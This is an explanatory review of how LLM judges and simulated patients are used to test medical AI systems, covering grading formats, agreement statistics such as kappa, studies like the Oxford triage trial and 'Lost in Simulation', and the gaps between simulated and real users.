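# LLM judges and simulated patients in medical AI evaluation: what they miss and what clinical validation must add

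## How AI models are used to grade and test medical AI

Medical AI systems built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answer patients' questions, draft clinical notes, summarise records and book appointments. Most of their output is free text. Before a hospital or company uses such a system with patients, someone has to find out how often that text is wrong, incomplete or dangerous, and developers increasingly use other language models to do this. One model, called a simulated patient, plays the patient in a conversation with the system under test. Another, called an LLM judge (or judge for short), grades the result, usually against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for a good answer.

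### Why free-text answers are hard to grade

Unlike multiple-choice questions, patients' questions don't come with an answer key. Two good replies to the same question may share few words, and an entirely accurate reply can fail to mention the symptom that should send the patient to hospital.

Older automatic measures compare the text with a reference answer. ROUGE, one of the best known, counts shared words and phrases. "Take ibuprofen with warfarin" and "never take ibuprofen with warfarin" differ by one word, so ROUGE scores them as nearly identical. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* that such measures lack sensitivity to factual accuracy and clinical relevance. Their earlier work found that the scores correlate poorly with human evaluation of medical text.

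That leaves clinicians, who are slow and expensive. Croxford and colleagues found that a physician needed about ten minutes to score one AI summary of a patient's records on a nine-item form. Their best judge, a small OpenAI reasoning model, took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger task, in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patients' records, or roughly seven minutes per statement. These comparisons somewhat understate the work a judge requires. The five cents covers only running it, and Croxford and colleagues could tell that it worked only because physicians had already scored 200 summaries by hand.

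Clinicians also disagree with one another. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of physicians independently judged whether AI answers met 911 rubric criteria, and they agreed on 75.6% of them. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people did the grading. Panels generally had five members or fewer, most often from a single specialty, and the most commonly reported limitation was the subjectivity of the raters. The clinicians' verdicts that researchers use as reference labels to check LLM judges are therefore imperfect themselves.

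The use of LLMs as judges came from the evaluation of general-purpose chatbots. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) recounts that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time on which chatbot answer was better. They also found that LLM judges favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. Medical evaluators later adopted similar techniques, according to *MedPI* (2026), a paper on testing patient-facing AI. The 85% figure measures agreement on preferences between chat replies, so it is little evidence of whether a judge would notice a missed drug interaction.

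### The procedure, step by step

Two recent benchmarks (standard test sets) show the whole sequence. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can explain a discharge plan to a patient leaving hospital. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tests assistants that also act for the patient, for instance by booking an appointment or handling a prescription.

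The first step is to write a case. Jang and colleagues drew 320 cases from a database of hospital records and gave each patient a personality (such as anxious or distrustful), a level of education and health literacy, and a better or worse memory for past illnesses. The Amazon team used software to generate 1,200 cases, each starting from a medical condition, a severity and a task.

The simplest way to present the case to the system is a fixed question or a fixed stretch of conversation, to which the system writes one reply. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, works this way, and the broader MedHELM suite also scores static outputs. The alternative is a simulated patient, which replies to whatever the system says. In *DischargeBench*, a second, smaller model monitors the simulated patient and corrects it when it drifts out of character. The smaller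 model also ends the session, but only after the system has covered the required topics, both sides have said goodbye and at least ten turns have passed.

The system under test then answers each case, usually more than once, because the same model can respond differently each time. Jang and colleagues ran eight models five times each on all 320 cases, for a total of 12,800 sessions. One physician spending ten minutes on each session would need more than 2,000 hours to read them all.

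The LLM judge reads each session and answers yes/no questions on six areas, including new medication, follow-up appointments and the signs that should bring the patient back to hospital. Main questions have a weight of 1 and sub-questions 0.5. The score is the total weight of the topics covered divided by the total weight of the topics that applied to the patient. The Amazon benchmark uses a panel of judges and the same 102 criteria for every conversation.

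Jang and colleagues average the scores from the five runs of each case, then average across cases. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.70.

Finally, someone uses the score to make a decision, which need not be about deployment. Google researchers building a video version of AMIE, an experimental AI system for medical consultations, used a simulated patient and a judge on 20 scenarios to guide prompting and design during development, according to *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026). Jang and colleagues present their benchmark as a screening step, in which a strong score means that a model is ready for evaluation by humans but not for teaching patients.

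### Three ways to grade an answer

Suppose a patient writes, "I take warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. My knee hurts. Can I take ibuprofen for a few days?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A rubric for this question might have four items.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk with warfarin | +5 |
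| Names signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +3 |
| Suggests an alternative and a check with a pharmacist or doctor | +2 |
| States that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin | −6 |

Answer A advises the patient not to take ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk, and suggests taking paracetamol after calling the pharmacist. It does not mention signs of bleeding. Answer B says that taking ibuprofen with food for a few days is fine, but that the patient should go to hospital at once if they have black stools.

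In the first format, the judge scores one answer. HealthBench adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets and divides the sum by the total positive points available, which is 10 here. Hisada and colleagues use the same rule. Answer A earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, and Answer B earns (3 − 6) / 10 = −0.3. Many studies instead have the judge rate the answer from 1 to 5.

In the second format, the judge sees both answers and picks the better one, which should be A. This is often easier than giving a mark, but it doesn't show whether the chosen answer is good enough. If both answers are dangerous, the judge must still pick one unless ties are allowed. Judges may also favour whichever answer they see first, so careful studies run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time.

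The third format is pass or fail, which needs a rule as well as a rubric. Answer A passes if the pass mark is 0.6 but fails if the rule is to fail any answer that omits the bleeding signs, even though the judge's assessment of the answer is the same. Studies often combine formats. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), which describes a tool for training medical students, uses a judge that marks checklist items as met or not met and also gives scores from 1 to 5.

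### Measuring whether the judge is right

A judge is useful only if its verdicts match those competent clinicians would give. For example, a test could use 200 invented answers that clinicians have labelled harmful or acceptable, and have the judge flag the ones it rates as harmful.

| | Clinicians: harmful | Clinicians: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Judge does not flag | 8 | 162 | 170 |
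| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Prevalence is the share of all answers that are truly harmful (20 of 200, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (12 of 20, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable answers that the judge flags (18 of 180, or 10%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful (12 of 30, or 40%), and it matters most to someone who has to review the flags.

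Raw agreement is the share of answers on which judge and clinicians give the same verdict. Here it is (12 + 162) / 200, or 87%, which looks respectable for a judge that let 8 of 20 harmful answers through. Part of it is luck, because two raters who both say "acceptable" most of the time will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The judge flags 15% of answers and the clinicians label 10% harmful, so if the two were unrelated they would both say "harmful" 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of the time and both say "acceptable" 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of the time, 78% in all. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

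(0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A judge that never flagged anything would reach 90% raw agreement on these answers, higher than the judge in the table, but its kappa and sensitivity would both be 0.

When answers are marked on a scale, many studies report the correlation between the LLM judge's marks and the clinicians' marks, which shows whether they put the answers in a similar order. A judge that marks every answer one point too high still correlates perfectly with the clinicians, even though all its marks are wrong.

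### How widely judges are used

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest count, with 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026, compared with 49 in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026). Publication grew quickly, from 7 of the 134 studies in 2024 to 81 in 2025, with another 46 in the first two months of 2026.

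The largest group, 54 studies, uses judges on clinical decision support, mostly diagnosis and mental health. Another 28 studies cover clinical text processing (mainly notes and summaries), 24 cover medical knowledge and question answering, and 22 cover communication, such as patient education. Only 8 of the decision support studies concern treatment and only 5 concern clinical safety and quality, the areas where a missed error may do the most harm.

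OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the studies, Google's in 35, and Anthropic's in 27. GPT-4o was the most common single model, used in 34. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the newest models are largely missing from their evidence. Nearly every study (132) guided the judge with written instructions. Only 18 combined several judgments into one, 10 trained the judge on evaluation data, and 6 let it consult guidelines or records before judging.

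The review finds moderate to strong alignment between judges and experts, though it varies widely between tasks. Raw agreement ranges from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies (median 0.83). Ten studies report kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 (median 0.78), and 13 report correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 (median 0.69). Judges do better on narrow, checkable tasks, such as deciding whether a patient's record supports a statement (0.89), than on rating the quality of mental health counselling (0.73).

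These numbers are encouraging, but each range comes from a small fraction of the 134 studies, and individual results vary a lot with the set-up. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 when checking unaltered medical concepts and 0.24 when checking altered ones. A median over such results cannot replace testing a particular judge on a particular task. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for every criterion. It cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

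### Where errors can enter

Every step of the procedure can go wrong, starting with the cases and the rubric. A case set can leave out important patients or problems, and a rubric can omit a danger or carry over rules from another country. Hisada and colleagues compared HealthBench criteria machine-translated into Japanese with versions that physicians had adapted to Japanese medicine. Among the criteria whose text changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% from regrading alone. The ranking of the 18 models stayed roughly the same, so a leaderboard would not have revealed the changed verdicts.

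A simulated patient may be easier to talk to than a real one. It may also be too similar to the system it is testing. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tests a tool that helps people choose an antidepressant, and it uses GPT-4.1 for both the patient and the tool, though a model from another company does the judging. A judge may also share blind spots with a system from its own model family. Checking the judge against humans helps only if the humans can spot the errors, and the French training study used six annotators who had no medical training.

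Averaging loses information even when every verdict is correct. If nine answers score 0.9 and one scores −0.3, as the answer recommending ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin did, the mean is 0.78. That is higher than the 0.7 for answer A, which was safe but incomplete. The person who decides on deployment often sees only the mean. They cannot tell from GPT-5.5's 0.70 on the discharge checklist whether the missing 30% was the date of an appointment or the symptoms that should bring the patient back to hospital.

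## Simulated patients and how far they differ from real ones

### How developers build a simulated patient

To make a simulated patient, a developer gives a language model a case description, an instruction to play the person in it, and a rule for when to stop. The case description lists symptoms, medical history and usually some facts about the person's life.

The role instruction can be short. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues used one of about 80 words, adapted from earlier medical benchmarks. They told the model that it was a patient without medical knowledge, that it must not invent symptoms, and that it should use lay language and keep its messages reasonably short. The conversation ends when the simulated patient has answered the questions the researchers set.

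More recent instructions for simulated patients are more detailed. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a system for training medical AI in simulated clinics, a patient with low health literacy might mention "the little white heart pill" where the record has "atenolol 50 mg". The simulated patient keeps its replies under about 50 words and answers only the first question if the doctor asks several at once. Jang and colleagues gave their simulated discharge patients similar habits. A patient with little schooling may pretend to understand, while one with more schooling may follow "twice daily" but miss "with food".

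A simulated patient prompted with a case description tends to be an unusually good informant. A real patient with stomach pain has to notice what they feel, remember when it began, and decide which parts are worth mentioning. Whoever wrote the case description has already done this, and the model has the finished list in its prompt at every turn. Each repeat of the conversation uses the same list, so the model's answers stay consistent between runs.

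Simulated patients are probably polite because companies turn raw language models into chatbots by rewarding helpful, well-formed replies, and those habits carry over when a chatbot plays a customer or a patient. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary test that fits this explanation. On writing tasks, a small model without assistant training behaved more like real users than the same model with it.

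### The Oxford study

In a study published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, Bean and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether these differences matter for medical AI. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema, and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. The options were self-care, a routine GP visit, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

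The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could chat with an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as much as they liked. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions that had led to the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

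They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no human in between, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with an AI model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition: the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). A simulation alone would not have shown this, because it has no equivalent of a person who skips the chatbot and looks at the NHS website.

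Information was lost in both directions between the participants and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, far less often than when they were given the full scenario, so some of the necessary facts never reached them. Participants then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions overall.

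To see how this happened, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message contained only part of the relevant information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never mentioned any more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Several users mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies. One user deliberately held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions later.

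The models made mistakes of their own. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line. In the most worrying example, two people were given the scenario for a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one user to lie down in a dark room and correctly sent the other to emergency care.

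### What the 300 simulated conversations predicted

The simulated version used the same ten scenarios and the same three models, with ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model, or 300 in total. As the table shows, simulated patients did much better than real people. The averages also hide how little the ten simulated patients in each combination differed from one another. On the choice of care, 26 of the 30 combinations scored exactly 0% or 100% across their ten conversations. With so little variation, the simulation is unlikely to reproduce a case like the headache, where small differences in what two people typed led to opposite advice.

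Bean and colleagues also checked whether the simulation at least identified the scenarios that people found hard. For each model, they fitted a straight line to predict the human score on a scenario from the simulated score. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients score 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people do too. A slope of 0 would mean the simulated score doesn't help predict the human score.

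| Model giving advice | Slope for level of care | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for level of care slightly understate how well the simulation separates hard scenarios from easy ones. Suppose people scored 25% on every scenario where the simulation scored 0%, and 65% on every scenario where it scored 100%. The slope would be only 0.4 despite perfect separation, because human scores don't reach the extremes. This can't explain the slopes for relevant conditions, which are all zero or slightly negative. However, each line is fitted to only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest relationship.

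The participants were healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms, and Bean and colleagues note that they felt none of the urgency of a real emergency. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results, because a sick person has no written summary to copy from but can say where it hurts without looking it up.

The data also come from August to October 2024, and all three models have long been superseded. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance and expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks. They say it is unclear whether those gains would reach real users or only widen the gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with its help. A model that asks better follow-up questions could plausibly recover some of the missing symptoms. Showing that would take another study with people, because the simulated patients in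 this one did not reproduce the failure.

### "Lost in Simulation": whose behaviour the simulator matches

The Oxford study treats the public as one group. In their January 2026 preprint, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked whether simulated users stand in for some people better than for others. Their tasks were retail rather than medical and came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service requests such as order changes and returns. The agent was GPT-4o throughout, so this study, like the Oxford one, is limited by the age of the model it tested.

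The researchers ran all 115 retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer, and sorted them by how often the agent succeeded (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the time). They picked three tasks from each difficulty level. People then replaced the simulated customer, and each participant completed four of the 18 tasks. In the United States, the researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English in three age bands. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, they recruited only people aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 members, but the oldest African American group had 22.

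To measure how well simulated customers predicted results with real ones, they calculated a calibration error:

Calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here *i* is a difficulty level, hᵢ is the agent's success rate with human users at that level, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human-completed tasks at that level. The bars take the size of each difference, so an overestimate at one level can't cancel an underestimate at another. At the hardest level, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded in 30.8% of the US participants' attempts. At the level where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded in only 39.0% of the US participants' attempts. The differences are 30.8 and 21.0 points, and the error over those two levels is their average, 25.9. Over all six levels, the error for US participants was 15.1.

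| Participants | Agent's success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
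| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Because the six levels run evenly from 0% to 100%, the simulated success rate averages 50%. Speakers of Standard American English had almost exactly the same average, while speakers of African American Vernacular English averaged about 11 points less. The gap grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest. The overall dialect difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

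τ-bench scores a task by checking the final state of a database and searching the agent's messages for required information. No LLM judge was involved, so these gaps arose in the conversations and are separate from any difference in how accurately judges grade particular patient groups. The design does not isolate dialect as the cause, since the two US groups also differed by race and perhaps in other ways that the adjustment missed.

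The calibration errors are probably somewhat too high. The researchers sorted the tasks by simulated success over only five runs, so some tasks will have scored 0% or 100% partly by luck. Even a perfect simulator would give less extreme scores if those tasks were run again, and the difference would count here as an error. This can't explain the differences between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated scores.

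Simulation also gave a misleading picture of why tasks failed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was to blame in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people. The user was to blame in 62.2% of the failures with people, often because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A developer working from the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's execution and see less of the user errors involved in most failures with people.

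Seshadri and colleagues suggest that longer conversations, such as those in healthcare, might amplify the effects of personal style and culture, but say this needs testing.

### Message length, politeness and volunteered information

Several other groups measured how simulated users write. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, studied people looking up information in conversation with a search system. For a medical comparison, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, took 21 recorded consultations about respiratory problems, in which human actors had played the patients, and gave the doctors' questions one by one to ten language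 models.

| Measure | Simulated | Human | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message, search | 37.5 | 12.8 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Words per turn, medical | 11.8 to 89.7 | 12.9 | Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues |
| Short messages, customer service | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 29.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite turns, customer service | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 15.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Turns with polite phrases, retail | 39.2% | 19.9% | Seshadri and colleagues |
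| Interjections per turn ("um", "well"), medical | 0.48 to 0.96 | 1.12 | Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues |

The length of simulated turns depends heavily on the model and the set-up. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about as much per turn as the actors, while an older Mistral model wrote seven times as much. Seshadri and colleagues found no great difference in words per turn. Excess politeness, by contrast, appeared in both customer service studies.

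For testing medical AI, the more important difference is how much information users volunteer. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a simulated customer might open with a name, an email address, an order number and the date of purchase, while a real one typically just says they need help with a return. Real customers also complained when the agent got something wrong, whereas simulated ones tended to politely try another approach. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

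In the medical study, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues measured how close each answer was in meaning to the doctor's question, and all ten models stayed closer than the actors did. Real patients sometimes go off topic and mention something useful, such as new tablets the doctor hadn't asked about. A simulated patient that keeps to the question is less likely to do so.

*PSI-Bench* (2026) extends the comparison to simulated patients with depression, which developers use to train counsellors. It also reports that the simulated patients behave differently from human ones, and that the differences vary with the simulation method and the model's size and family.

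Comparing results from several simulators offers limited protection against unrealistic behaviour in any one of them. Mehri and colleagues tested 24 simulators against 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They had a model describe each user's behaviour, grouped similar descriptions, and measured how differently real and simulated users were distributed across the groups, with 0 meaning identical distributions. On coding, two sets of real users differed by 0.03, while the best simulators differed from real users by about 0.25. On writing, even the closest simulator differed by more than 0.4. Most of the simulators resembled one another, so if three of them give similar results for a medical chatbot, the reason may be that they are unrealistic in the same ways.

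### Attempts to close the gap

The easiest remedy is to give simulated users better instructions, but results have been mixed. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated users to be less polite reduced the calibration error for some of the worst-served groups. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings about how people behave and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated users' habits became more human, but their overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the study's 100-point index, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Zhou and colleagues note that such a small experiment doesn't rule out a better prompt.

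Zerhoudi and colleagues give stronger evidence that prompting can make a simulator only so realistic. They trained a classifier to tell real search users from simulated ones, scored so that 0.5 means it is guessing and 1 means it is always right. The classifier scored 0.88 on their default simulator. A hand-written request for terse messages, an automated search for better prompts, and real examples in the prompt all left the score at 0.85 or above. When they then fine-tuned a small model (continued its training) on real users' messages, the score fell to 0.45, no better than guessing.

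The added realism also changed the evaluation. On turns where real users found no relevant passage, the prompted simulator still found one 57% of the time. Asking it for shorter messages reduced its overestimate of search quality but didn't remove it, while the fine-tuned model showed no detectable bias. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore provide evidence that unrealistic simulated users hide search failures and that fine-tuning can fix this.

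Training an assistant against simulated users raises the same issue. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical chatbots against different simulators and had 283 people compare them. People preferred the chatbot trained against a role-playing model to the untrained version 51% of the time, which was no measurable benefit. When the simulator was fine-tuned on real conversations, they preferred the trained chatbot 58% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user did not help.

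Fine-tuning does not always make a simulator more realistic. Zhou and colleagues included four simulators that other teams had fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation, and all four scored below the best general-purpose models. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Fine-tuning succeeded when the training data resembled the test conversations. Such data is especially hard to get in medicine because privacy rules keep researchers from seeing most real consultations, which is why Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues used actors.

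Medical developers have mostly tried to add the missing difficulty by design. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes a simulated patient that reports its symptoms more vaguely. Three physicians compared its replies with those of a standard simulator in 41 scenarios. They preferred the vaguer patient in 46.3% and the standard one in 24.4%, and rated the rest as comparable. The physicians' agreement was barely better than chance (coefficient 0.06), but it rose to 0.48 for cases in their own field where they gave a definite verdict.

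*VeriSim* (2026) adds what it calls communication noise to the simulated patient's messages. This noise lowered three medical models' scores by 15.6 to 22.4 points. The models are several years old, but the drop shows how much a test result can depend on the patient being easy to understand. It doesn't show that real patients are unclear in the same way.

### Evidence that simulators are close to people

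Some studies reach more favourable conclusions. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, compared several simulated patients with human ones in conversations about which hospital department to visit. GPT-4o came closest to the humans on all four of their measures, with similar dialogue structure and efficiency. The systems under test showed largely the same performance trends when a DeepSeek model replaced GPT-4o as the simulated patient.

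However, the human "patients" were three physicians. A physician playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and how to describe them, so this comparison is least likely to reveal the problem that Bean and colleagues found. The paper's own data show how much difference that knowledge makes. In a separate test, doctors assigned 87% of cases to the right department and laypeople 55%.

*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) reports a Turing test, in which people try to tell machine-written replies from human ones. The study used 44 simulated patients built from scripts based on consultations with people acting as patients. Participants identified the machine's replies less often than they would have by guessing. This is good evidence that the replies are believable, which may be enough for teaching students to take a history, but it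 is weaker evidence that the simulated patients are suitable for testing medical AI. The machine's replies may have fit participants' idea of a patient better than the human's did. A believable reply can also be far more complete than the one a typical patient would give.

Other endorsements come from the developers. *MedPI* describes simulated patients who became confused by unexplained jargon and grew more anxious when the AI doctor had a poor bedside manner. Human evaluators rated the realism of the conversations in *VeriSim* at 4.05 out of 5. Both findings concern how realistic the patients seem to an observer, so neither shows that a medical AI system would get the same score with real patients.

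The most interesting result in favour of simulated users comes from Zhou and colleagues, who collected three separate sets of human conversations and so could compute a calibration error between one group of people and another. That error was 8.1 points. GPT-4o's error as a simulated user was nearly as low, at 9.6 points, even though half its turns were polite and almost none were short. A simulator can evidently write nothing like a person and still produce roughly the right success rate, at least in customer service with that particular agent. This may not carry over to a task in which success depends on which symptoms the user chooses to mention.

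### What simulation is still good for

Simulation is better at ranking systems than at predicting how well each will serve people. Zerhoudi and colleagues had their simulator rank twelve search systems and compared its ranking with one based on human assessors' judgments. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.66 on one set of conversations and 0.91 on two others. For the six systems closest in quality, it fell to 0.33 on the first set, so small differences on a leaderboard deserve little trust. The simulator's ranking depended on the model's judgments of which passages were relevant. It held up when the researchers removed the simulated user's persona, so it gives little support for realistic role-play.

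Simulated patients also suit regression testing, where a developer repeats the same cases after every change to check whether anything has broken. Their consistency is useful here, though it makes them poor substitutes for a varied public. Developers can also use them to rehearse situations that would be unethical or impractical to stage with real patients. *ResidencyRL*, for instance, adds instructions for difficult behaviour to its ordinary simulated patients to test safety.

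If a system misses a heart attack after a cooperative simulated patient has described every symptom, the developer has a reason to fix it before involving anyone else. Catching the heart attack shows only that the system can do so when someone supplies the facts. Failures also need checking, because *Lost in Simulation* found that people sometimes succeeded at tasks where the simulated user always failed.

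Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every domain. Developers should report whether the ranking and main conclusions hold with people. They should also keep the human conversations used to improve a simulator separate from the ones used to test it.

For a patient-facing chatbot, this step costs far less than a trial with patients. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks and paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each. That comes to about £2,900, not counting the doctors' time or the cost of running the study.

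## What agreement with clinicians shows and hides

An LLM judge can grade a test conversation in seconds, whether the patient was real or simulated. The main argument for trusting the grade is that good judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Several research groups have found this on quite different tasks. How reassuring this finding is depends on how well the physicians agree with one another and on which answers the judge gets wrong.

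### The case for LLM judges

In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. The developers had physicians make the same decisions for 34 criteria that apply to many of the conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between the judge and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. The judge's macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and each score is high when a rater gives that label to most of the items that deserve it and few that don't. Although physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, a judge that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

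For the broader MedHELM suite, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of three models, which they call a jury. They compared the jury with clinicians using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The jury's correlation with clinicians was 0.47, and the average correlation between clinicians was 0.43.

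Three other studies compare judges with clinicians in a similar way. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) has a jury of ten models check whether clinical summaries contain particular facts, and compares its verdicts with the majority vote of seven physicians. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury and a second human panel score cases that expert panels had already scored. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compares a judge with a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee on 640 answers to questions about eye problems.

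| Study | What the raters graded | Judge and clinicians | Clinicians and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | Clinical notes and health answers (intraclass correlation) | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* | Facts in summaries (kappa) | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* | Diagnoses (rank correlation) | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Accuracy (kappa) | 0.79 and 0.75 | 0.66 |
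| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* | Completeness (kappa) | 0.44 and 0.47 | 0.57 |

The judges do better in every row except completeness, which requires noticing what an answer leaves out. When a judge and human reviewers disagree, the judge is sometimes right. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4o judge that detected medications wrongly included in an answer about asthma after human reviewers had missed them.

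The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The MedHELM comparison used only 56 outputs, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On the 31 clinical notes, the jury's agreement was 0.31, lower than the clinicians' (0.46) and ROUGE's (0.45). Bedi and colleagues also standardised each rater's scores before comparing them, so marking every output too generously would not have lowered the jury's agreement. In the inpatient study, the second human panel scored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the jury.

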